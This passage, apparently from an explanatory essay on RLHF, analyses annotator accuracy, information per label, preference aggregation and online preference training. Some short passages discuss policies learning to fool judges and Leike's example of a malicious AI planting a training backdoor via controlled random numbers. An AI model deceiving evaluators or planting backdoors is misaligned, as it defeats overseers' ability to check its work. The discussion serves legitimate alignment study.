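expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × working time

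The older GPT-4o had a w of 12.5%, which gives an expected time of about 460 minutes, longer than the 404 minutes the professional would have taken without it. GPT-5 had a w of 39%, which gives an expected time of about 360 minutes, a modest reduction from 404.

Neither study tests whether people can judge work they could not do. The annotators who compared summaries could also write them, and the reviewers of professional work were qualified in the relevant occupation. The timings show how much effort comparisons save such people, but not how accurate their judgements were or how much worse an unqualified person's would have been.

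### What different tasks require of a judge

People can recognise some qualities immediately, such as whether a joke is funny or whether a simulated robot has fallen over. Image labelling gives a rough measure of how much less effort it takes to judge an answer than to produce one. *A Taught-Obesrve-Ask (TOA) Method for Object Detection with Critical Supervision* (2017) cites earlier findings that drawing a tight box around an object takes 26 to 42 seconds, while answering a yes-or-no question takes 1.6 seconds. In its own trials, scanning a whole image for missing objects took 2.6 seconds, so even in this simple task, checking for omissions was slower than answering one question. The Llama 2 argument is most convincing for tasks like writing jokes, where the judge's reaction is a large part of what makes the answer good, and where people who cannot write jokes still know best which ones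 made them laugh.

Patients can tell whether medical advice is clear and kind, but most cannot tell whether it recommends the right dose. Leike describes a similar problem with nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or the amount of active ingredient that their makers claim. Testing them takes expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can only take them and see how they feel, and low-quality products are often widespread. Developers can hire doctors to judge medical answers. Many of those doctors could write good advice themselves, but comparing answers would still save them time, and might show them a diagnosis that they would not have thought of but can recognise as correct.

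Judging a long proof or a detailed report carefully can take about as much work as writing it. A reader may reject a proof after finding one mistake on the first page, but has to follow every step before accepting it. A judge would have to go back to the accounts and repeat much of the analysis to choose properly between two reports on a company's finances. A judge with ten minutes can compare the writing and layout, and perhaps check a few figures.

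A business plan is even harder to judge, because its results are not yet known. An experienced investor may predict better than a beginner which of two plans will make more money, but both can only forecast. After a few years, the accounts will show how the chosen plan did, but probably not how the rejected one would have done. Leike considers it an important open question how much easier evaluation is than generation when the judge has no feedback from the real world.

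Many requests combine several of these difficulties. Suppose someone asks a model about chest pain. Anyone can judge the tone of the answer, a doctor can judge the list of possible causes, and nobody can know until later whether the advice helped. The annotator makes one choice that covers all three, and it may depend mostly on the tone unless the instructions and the annotator's training prevent that.

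### Why an opinion is not enough

Annotators can give an opinion on any of these tasks, but their opinions are useful for training only if they tend to prefer the better answer. Even well-qualified judges often disagree. The professionals who compared work for Patwardhan and colleagues spent over an hour on each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined cases that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they rated GPT-5's work as better 23% of the time.

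Agreement alone would not prove that the judges were right, since they could all have missed the same error. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same professionals' work as a point of reference. It treats such comparisons as a measure of relative judged quality rather than absolute quality, and does not assume that the professionals' work is free of errors.

A simple model shows when imperfect judges are good enough. Suppose that one of two answers contains a serious error and the other is sound. The judge notices the error with probability q and then picks the sound answer. A judge who misses the error goes by general impression, and picks the flawed answer with probability a. The chance of picking the sound answer is then

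1 − (1 − q) × a

If judges comparing a sound answer with a flawed one notice the error 30% of the time and otherwise choose at random, they pick the sound answer 65% of the time (30% plus half of the remaining 70%). Over many comparisons, a reward model can learn to prefer sound answers even though the judges missed most of the errors. This supports the argument that judges need only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

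But suppose the flawed answer is also more confident and better written, so that judges who miss the error pick it 80% of the time. With q still at 0.3, they now choose the sound answer only 44% of the time. Training on their choices would make the error more common, and collecting more choices from the same judges would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model. The judges' opinions might be sincere and consistent over time but still unreliable.

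Training can change both numbers, because the policy learns to write whatever judges prefer. If judges prefer attractive but mistaken answers, the policy will produce more of them, and its remaining errors will tend to be ones judges overlook. A commenter discussing *A minimal viable product for alignment* concluded that evaluation is not really easier than generation in this situation, since rewarding research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Another participant replied that it was very unclear how big this problem would be for alignment research. However, experiments on other tasks have since found judges preferring worse answers.

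Leike accepts that answers designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. He gives the example of a malicious AI system that writes code for training another model. It could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. q would be close to zero for a reviewer who did not know this was possible, however long the review took.

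## How much does one comparison tell, and what if judges disagree?

Judges who usually pick the better answer still convey little with each choice. A pairwise choice has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when either answer is equally likely. Formats with more possible answers have higher limits:

| Format | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
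|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down on one completion | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice between two completions | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best of four completions | 4 | 2 bits |
| Choice between two, graded on six steps | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Score out of ten for one completion | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Full ranking of four completions | 24 | 4.6 bits |

The information in a judgment, measured in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A ranking of four completions gives the order of six pairs but carries less than six bits, because some of those orders follow from others. For example, a judge who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C.

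These limits would favour scores over pairwise choices if people used the whole scale consistently. But many items may get top marks, and the scores then don't show how to order the best ones. Thumbs up or down has the same weakness, more severely. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats any rating as a comparison with an imaginary item exactly at the threshold of approval. A thumbs-up places a completion above that threshold, but two completions that both get a thumbs-up remain unordered.

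Ratings are quick, though, and people give far more of them than comparisons. In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues found that a mixture of ratings and comparisons could beat either format alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. The result depends on how well the simulated judgements match those of real people.

Asking judges how confident they are in each choice adds some information about doubtful cases. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators mark their confidence on a nine-point scale running from one summary to the other. Low-confidence choices improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but the model did worse without them.

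### When comparing beats scoring

Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores, using a program with access to the true reward in place of human judges to eliminate human error. The program either identified which of two clips had earned more reward or gave the exact total for each clip. In simulated robotics, learning from comparisons worked much better. In Atari games, the two formats often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

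The robotics result needs explaining because the exact totals contained more information. Christiano's team thought the likely cause was that rewards in those tasks vary greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard for a network to predict. To predict a comparison, the network only has to get the order right. In the Atari games, the team had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which removed the difficulty. The experiment therefore concerns how easily a network learns from each format, but the team used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

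Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the human side. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Some workers estimated a number for each item, and others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers then turned the estimates into choices, by checking which of two consecutive items had received the higher number, and counted how often each group had the order wrong. Five of the tasks had known answers:

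| Task | Wrong order, comparing | Wrong order, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Scores may be less useful than choices, even though anyone can turn two scores into a choice. The workers' results suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. For example, someone may have little idea how many miles apart two cities are and still see at once which of two journeys is longer.

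A comparison can be less error-prone than a score and still be less useful, because it carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore pooled the answers of five workers at a time and used them to reconstruct the true values. For distances, the squared error was 0.330 with scores and roughly half that, 0.168, with comparisons. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced the error rate only slightly, scores did slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave the better ordering in all three tasks they analysed this way. Their rule is that comparing works better when its noise per answer is low enough relative to that of scoring, and the threshold does not depend on the number of items or answers. They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

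The accuracy of the results also depends on which pairs judges compare. Suppose judges compare items freely within each of two halves of a collection, but only one pair links the halves. That pair then provides the only evidence of how the halves compare. Shah and colleagues show that their bound on the error grows with the cube of the number of items in such a design, and with the square if the comparisons are spread evenly.

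Averaging ratings creates a further problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that averaging marks out of five can reverse a judge's true preference between two systems, even if the judge uses the scale perfectly. Suppose the judge values each text somewhere between 0 and 5 and rounds up to a whole mark. Half of system X's texts are worth 2.0 and half 4.0, for a true average of 3.0. Half of system Y's are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, for a true average of 2.6. After rounding, X still averages 3.0, but Y's marks become 3 and 4, which average 3.5, so the worse system scores higher. Judges also use scales differently. If one marks between 0 and 10 out of 100 and another between 90 and 100, a plain average of their marks has no clear meaning.

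Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 people rate stories by a human writer and four sizes of GPT-3. Based on earlier research, they expected five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Averaged ratings recovered two of the five. Their own method recovered all five. It has people read several stories from each system and then estimate the chance that one system is the better writer, rather than compare texts in pairs. They also object to ordinary pairwise comparison, because a system that occasionally fails disastrously can win most comparisons and still be the worse choice, since each disaster counts as only one loss.

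Machine translation moved from comparisons to scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recount that the field's main annual competition ranked systems by comparisons until 2016, then adopted scores from 0 to 100 the next year, after a trial showed that they gave much the same order. But translators have reference translations that help fix the top of the scale, and a poem has no such reference. Most of the studies that Fageot and colleagues review favour comparisons, and they know of only one that argues the opposite.

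### How often judges agree

In OpenAI's 2019 project, annotators liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their annotators closely. New recruits did paid practice comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Before comparing two summaries, annotators also wrote down their interpretation of each one without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

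On pairs of summaries from one small fine-tuned model, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Given those margins, the difference may be due to chance, but annotators agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two varied samples from the same trained policy, and the easiest were between a sample from a model that had only been fine-tuned and the human-written summary. Later rounds of training may therefore yield less reliable choices, since a policy that has become uniformly good produces samples that are hard to rank.

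*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of what annotators are for, reports that Ouyang and colleagues used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cut-off when they selected annotators for InstructGPT. This cut-off, the summarisation rates and the 71% agreement among the professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study come from different tasks and exclude ties in different ways, so the small differences between them mean little.

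### What one label is worth

An agreement rate can be converted into an error rate under some strong assumptions. Suppose that one of two summaries really is better, that every judge picks it with the same probability p, and that judges make their errors independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 73% means

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is p = 0.84, so each judge is right about 84% of the time. This is higher than the agreement rate because the judges disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

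If either summary was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a label from such a judge carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is about 0.36. It would take at least three of these labels to carry as much as one label from a judge who never errs. Asking several judges and taking the majority helps considerably. Three judges reach the right verdict if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which gives p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 93%. With five judges the figure is 97%.

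| Two judges agree | One judge is right | Information in one label | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 0.23 bit | 87% | 92% |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bit | 93% | 97% |
| 85% | 92% | 0.59 bit | 98% | over 99% |

Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the model above. On pairs that enough annotators had judged, single annotators agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If annotators and researchers are equally accurate, the model predicts a rise from 72% to 78%. The majority verdict is right more often than that, but agreement is lower because the researcher is still wrong about one time in six.

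The match was not guaranteed. Suppose everyone judges 46% of pairs correctly and guesses on the rest because they are too close. Two judges would again agree 73% of the time, but a majority of five, or even five hundred, would be right no more often than a single judge. Real collections presumably contain some pairs of each kind, so the table gives the most that averaging could achieve at a given agreement rate. A majority vote also can't correct errors that most judges share, such as favoring confident writing.

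Although averaging helps, Stiennon's team usually collected one label per pair. This makes sense for training, because five labels on five different pairs carry about 1.8 bits in total, while five labels on the same pair can carry at most one bit, since they all concern a single yes-or-no question. A reward model can average out the errors across similar pairs. Leaving out the annotators with poorer agreement did not improve Stiennon's reward model, which fits the idea that a noisy label still carries some information. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where each verdict has to be trustworthy by itself. Wang and colleagues used three to five judges per pair in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which would make each verdict 93% to 97% accurate if their judges resembled those in the middle row of the table.

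Christiano and colleagues also trained robots on the oracle's choices, so they could compare human labels directly with perfect ones. Depending on the task, a human label was worth between half an oracle label and a whole one. In one task human labels worked better than the oracle's, apparently because the instructions gave people a useful hint by telling them to favour a robot that stayed upright.

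A label carries less information when it is easy to predict. Choosing a sonnet over a string of random letters teaches the reward model almost nothing. Christiano's team therefore trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random, and the team called this measure of uncertainty crude.

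### Disagreement without error

The calculation so far has assumed that one summary is actually better. Suppose instead that neither is, and that 84% of people sincerely prefer the first. Two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time, and a majority of five will choose the first summary 97% of the time. These are the same figures as before, so we can't tell from agreement rates alone whether judges are making mistakes or have different tastes.

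When Stiennon's researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of their disagreement was therefore probably due to oversight, such as one person missing a detail in the post, although colleagues can also talk each other into conformity. Discussion wouldn't settle differences in taste, such as whether a joke about goldfish is funnier than one about cats.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is the judge's identity. Another is the criterion the judge used, which varies within Bai and colleagues' dataset because it combines choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness. The paper illustrates the problem with an assistant that helps American students apply to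 college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a few users need the grant badly.

Some invented numbers show what a single score does to these two groups. Let usefulness run from 0 to 1:

| | Share of users | General advice | Grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
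| Low-income students | 20% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average over all users | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Grant information is more useful on average, but if each student picks the answer more useful to them, general advice wins 80% of the comparisons. The reward model fits that rate by scoring general advice higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the best policy gives general advice 80% of the time when the KL penalty's weight β is 1, and 94% when β is 0.5. In the second case, the answer low-income students chose appears only 6% of the time, although every student chose sincerely and correctly. More labels would only make the estimate of the 80% more precise.

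A choice records which answer a person prefers, but not how much is at stake. The prompt also leaves out relevant information. If it mentioned the student's family income, a reward model could learn to score grant information highly for the students who need it.

### A score as the result of an election

With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which answers the judges saw. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when judges compare every pair equally often, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for each rival a voter ranks below them.

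Suppose 60% of judges rank three completions A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C in 60% of comparisons each, so its average is 60%. B beats A in only 40%, but it beats C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most judges prefer A to B. If the data left out C, which no judge ranks first, A would score highest.

B may well be the better compromise, since no judge ranks it last. But few developers would expect the choice between A and B to depend on how many poor completions happened to be in the sample.

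Judges who understand the rule can also exploit it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average drops to 40% and C's rises to 50%, while A's stays at 60%, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges who want to influence a model have this incentive.

A partial remedy is to train a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each completion instead of a single number. A wide range means that judges may disagree about the completion. On the data that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, this approach detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for which criterion was in use. Preferring completions whose range has no very low scores also made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

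### When no order fits

Scores cannot represent some patterns of preference. Suppose three equal groups of judges rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of judges then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These combined preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle, even though each judge is consistent. To match them, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible. A Bradley-Terry model fits them best by giving all three answers the same score, so it predicts a 50% win rate for each pair when the real rate is 67%.

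Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies instead of using scores. Each policy produces a completion, and the payoff is the margin by which judges prefer one to the other. The method looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent, while a KL limit keeps both policies close to the reference model. Without that limit, the solution in the circular example is to produce each completion a third of the time, so that no opponent can win more than half of the comparisons. A policy that always produced A would lose two-thirds of them to one that always produced C.

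*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares this method with RLHF and DPO by how much average usefulness each can lose. The paper defines distortion as the highest average usefulness any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 1 is therefore perfect, while a distortion of 2 means users get half of what was possible.

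Unlike the students above, people in their analysis choose with some randomness. Each person prefers A to B with probability sigmoid(s × difference in usefulness), where a higher s means the person picks the more useful answer more reliably. This randomness helps because the results then reflect how strong each preference is. At s = 1, high-income students are nearly indifferent and pick general advice only 52% of the time, while low-income students pick grant information 69% of the time. Over all users, grant information wins 52% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks the two answers correctly by average usefulness. As s increases, the result gets closer to a headcount, because each group chooses its own favourite more reliably. At s = 10, general advice wins 58% of comparisons.

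Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each person contributes one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the distortion is at least

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

For large s this is close to s/2. At s = 5 it is about 2.5, so even the best possible method may deliver only 40% of the attainable average. Nash learning matches this lower bound for any population, reference model and KL limit. With no KL limit, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about s, twice that of Nash learning, and at most proportional to s². With a KL limit it can grow exponentially in s, and it has no upper bound if the two completions in a pair are not sampled independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

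These are worst cases, found by searching for the least favourable population, not estimates of how much real users lose. The analysis also considers one prompt at a time and assumes that usefulness to one person can be added to usefulness to another. Nash learning doesn't specifically protect minorities either. Its guarantee covers the average over all users, and a small group can do badly even when that average is good. If 80% of users reliably prefer general advice, no other policy can beat one that always gives it, and Nash learning without a KL limit will choose that policy.

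### Whose judgement do the labels stand for?

Whether to remove disagreement as an error or preserve it as a fact depends on what annotators are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) and argues that developers usually don't state which one they have chosen.

In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' preferences to more cases than the designers have time for. In that case, designers should recruit people who judge as they do, test them against answers prepared in advance, and overrule them when they differ. Coyne places Ouyang and colleagues here because they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Coyne also includes Stiennon and colleagues, who defined a good summary by their own judgement. For this purpose, the 77% agreement between annotators and researchers is the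 right measure of success, and it doesn't matter that Stiennon's annotators were unrepresentative. Of the 21 who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was 60 or older.

Annotators who serve as evidence help establish something the designers do not already know. If the question is whether a recommended dose is correct, developers should ask people with medical knowledge, and agreement among them is a reasonable sign of accuracy. If the question is what a community finds offensive, developers need a representative sample of that community, and the split in its answers is part of the finding, so a 60–40 split should not be reported as unanimous. Coyne reads Bai and colleagues as treating annotators as evidence, since they let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select the workers for agreement.

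The third possibility is that annotators have authority, meaning that their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its members would have to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer would have to agree in advance to accept their decisions. Removing people for disagreeing with the designers, or with each other, would defeat the purpose.

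One objection is that annotators work for the developer, who writes the questions and decides how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. Annotators could therefore have authority, but they have little if the company can dismiss them at will.

Coyne suggests different roles for different questions:

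| Question | Suggested role | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | People who share the designers' taste |
| Is the stated dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence about a community | A representative sample of the community |
| Should the model take a side in a political dispute? | Authority | A random, representative group with a binding say |

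Some of these assignments are debatable. He gives style to the designers partly because they own the product and have a reputation at stake, but users have to live with the style. He notes that the company is clearly responsible under the extension role, while under the other two it can say that it deferred to experts or to the public. He warns against companies that claim to defer to annotators but select and correct them until they agree with the company.

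Combining two roles can undermine both. A developer who wants to learn community standards but rejects applicants for disagreeing with the research team will mostly learn the team's standards. Vague instructions cause a similar problem. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and an annotator could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, public opinion or personal judgement. If annotators choose different standards, that choice becomes another hidden context in the data. Coyne suspects that it accounts for some of the low agreement rates in published work.

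Coyne recommends separate comparisons for separate qualities, each with its own annotators and instructions. For a medical answer, a doctor would judge the dose and someone else the tone. This would cost more, and the results would still have to be combined, since the model can give only one answer. Someone must decide how to weigh accuracy against tone, and Coyne observes that the designers again face the same three options: they can decide themselves, look for evidence, or let a representative group decide.

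## Where do answers better than the human examples come from?

Any improvement has to start from an answer the policy generates itself, because a comparison doesn't give it one to copy. The policy samples its words, so the same prompt can produce a good summary one time and a poor one the next. A judge picks the better of two, and training makes answers like it more likely. The next pair then comes from a policy whose typical answers resemble the last round's winners.

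Training on comparisons can make a model's answers better on average than the human demonstrations, as an idealised example shows. Suppose the quality of the model's answers follows a bell curve, and the demonstrations average 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the model's mean. Perfect supervised fine-tuning would raise the model's mean by 1.0 and no further. The better of two random answers is on average 0.56 above the mean. If each round of comparisons raised the mean to the winners' average without narrowing the spread, the model would be 1.13 above its starting mean after two rounds. If judges were right only 84% of the time, on close and easy pairs alike, each round would raise the mean by 0.38, and the model would pass the demonstrations in the third round.

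Real training improves answers less than this, because the spread usually narrows as the policy settles into a style and the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. The calculation also assumes that judges can still recognise the better of two answers when they couldn't have written either.

### What the policy never writes

Judges can only pick from what the policy produces. An answer with a probability of 0.05 appears at least once in 16 draws 56% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56. Rarer answers quickly get out of reach:

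| Probability of the answer | Chance of seeing it in 16 draws | Draws needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 14 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 693 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | about 693,000 |

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives the strictest version of this limit: even a good reward model cannot recover a correct line of reasoning if the reference model gives it zero probability. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some probability, however tiny, so the limit is how many samples developers can generate.

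Repeated rounds of training relax this limit when judges can reward the parts of a good answer separately. Suppose an ideal summary needs six qualities, such as correct names and a clear first sentence, and each appears independently in 10% of completions. Only one completion in a million has all six. But in 18% of random pairs, one summary has the correct names and the other doesn't, so the reward model can learn to score correct names higher without ever seeing an ideal summary. If a round of training multiplies the odds of each quality by nine, each goes from 10% to 50%, and one completion in 64 has all six. A second such round raises each quality to 90%, and 53% of completions then have all six.

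Extra rounds help much less when an answer depends on a single insight that can't be broken into smaller steps. Until a sampled answer contains that insight, judges have no reason to prefer the answers that came closest to it.

The example also assumes that the second round measures its KL penalty from the first round's policy. If every round uses the original reference model instead, the best policy stays the same, and new comparisons only help training find it. But moving the reference model each round has a danger too, as Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. If the scores don't change, K rounds multiply each original probability by exp(K × r/β), so the policy ends up writing only the highest-scoring answer. They tested REBEL, a method that moves the reference this way, on a chat model, and its win rate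 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

Even with a fixed reference model, fresh samples make learning much more efficient. Kim and colleagues analyse this through coverage, meaning how well the sampled answers represent those the best policy would write. If every sample comes from the policy itself, the first batch has to be large enough to make up for the starting model's poor coverage. The updated policy is then closer to the target, so the next batch is more informative. Where coverage is the main obstacle, a learner restricted to the starting model's samples may need four times as many comparisons to halve its remaining error, while one that samples from its latest policy needs only a fixed number of extra rounds. Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner can avoid the dependence on coverage, and finish in two rounds, if half of its samples come from prompts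 and answers chosen in advance to be informative. Both proofs assume that the class of policies is simple and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

The same team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started with a 32.0% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a chat benchmark that adjusts for length. Three rounds of DPO on fresh samples raised this to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. Training for three passes over one fixed set of pairs instead raised it to 41.3%. A reward model chose the preferred answers and an automatic evaluator compared the results, so the experiment tests the value of fresh samples but not of human judges.

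### Why it can help to learn a score first

Each of those rounds brought new judgments as well as new samples. Swamy and colleagues found that fresh samples help even without new judgments from outside. This is harder to explain, because a reward model that learns only from recorded choices cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the choices do, and sampling from the policy adds none.

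Their main theorem shows that direct fitting and the two-stage method return the same policy if the only reward models available are policies themselves. As in DPO, a policy p can double as a reward model, here by scoring each completion y with log p(y), the logarithm of the probability it assigns. Direct fitting finds the policy whose scores best explain the choices. The two-stage method finds the same scores, then looks for the policy with the highest average score plus entropy (a measure of variety, which replaces the KL penalty here). That policy gives each completion a probability proportional to exp(score). Since exp(log p(y)) is p(y), this is the same policy that direct fitting found.

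A second theorem extends the result to DPO and RLHF with a reference model, if the network can represent the best policies. Both theorems hold for any number of comparisons and any coverage, but they assume that training finds the exact optimum.

The experiments came out differently. Swamy and colleagues trained models from Pythia, an open family of language models, on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon's team had collected. For offline training, they ran DPO directly on the recorded choices. For online training, they fitted a reward model to the same choices, starting from the same fine-tuned model, and sampled 25 summaries of each post. They ran DPO with the summary the reward model scored highest as the chosen one and the summary it scored lowest as the rejected one. Offline and online training used the same optimiser, optimiser settings and number of training steps.

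With GPT-4o as the judge, online training's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO. The improved policy did better on the training objective too, so the gain did not come merely from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

Several existing explanations face objections. One is that text from the current policy is valuable in itself, but here a reward model that had learned from the old choices labeled that text. Another is that DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model, but both kinds of training used the same penalty, and in earlier work an explicit KL penalty closed only part of the gap. Extra samples might also make the search easier without adding information, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. More samples should then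 help more, but nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely changed the win rate.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data, such as the Reddit pairs, which came from many models. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset from one model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training from the starting model now only roughly matched offline DPO, but an online round still improved the offline policy. The team also found that separate reward models were more accurate than the scores implicit in a policy, on both unfamiliar and familiar text. Both had learned from the same data and the same starting model, so the advantage on familiar text still had to be explained.

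Swamy and colleagues propose that the explanation is the generation-verification gap, meaning that the rule for judging an answer can be simpler than the rule for producing one. Neural networks often learn simpler rules from fewer examples. In a maze, for example, a learner can score routes by knowing only that a route should reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze it needs to know the right direction at every point. Fitting a reward model first restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple score, whereas fitting a policy directly requires searching through all policies.

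They tested this in two ways. In best-of-n, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one brought no visible improvement. This is what one would expect if judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them. They also predicted that the advantage of online training would disappear on tasks where judging is as complex as writing, and tried two:

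- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, choosing the words is hardly more complex than scoring them. Online training added about one point of win rate at most.
- **Matching a reference.** The score was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written one. A perfect scorer would need to know the human summaries, and could then simply copy them. Online training added nothing, although another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

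*Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect support. Eight models were asked to write answers deserving each score from 1 to 5, and separately to choose between existing answers. The study then measured how closely the qualities that distinguished the chosen answers, or those written for higher scores, matched people's priorities. The best correlation was 0.289 for writing and 0.822 for choosing. When writing for a higher score, the models mostly made their answers longer. The low correlation for writing may be partly because deliberately writing a mediocre answer is an odd task.

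The proposal is still a conjecture, and Swamy's team claims only to have found less evidence against it than against its rivals. Nobody has measured how complex the rules inside these reward models and policies are. The proposal implies that online training should lose its advantage with enough data, but there were too few data to show this. The ROUGE-L result also has a simpler possible explanation. A reward model without access to the human summary will probably predict the score badly, and bad predictions would not help the policy, regardless of which task is more complex. All the experiments tested summarisation with one family of models, so it is unknown how far the explanation extends to code or long reports.

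### Learning from two weak answers

So far, better answers have entered training because the policy happened to write them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that training doesn't always need such answers. A model can improve by training on pairs in which both answers are weaker than its own, because the difference between them (the "delta") indicates a direction of improvement.

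Their simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. It had learned from the pairs to add headings, but not when to stop. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

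The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. For each of about 271,000 prompts, a small model wrote the chosen answer and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected answer. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better instead of having people compare the two. In a check on one dataset, GPT-4o agreed 80.5% of the time. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, Tülu averaged 57.2 on the benchmarks and scored 76.0 on GSM8K.

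| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's average | Tülu's average afterwards | Chosen model on GSM8K | Tülu on GSM8K afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |

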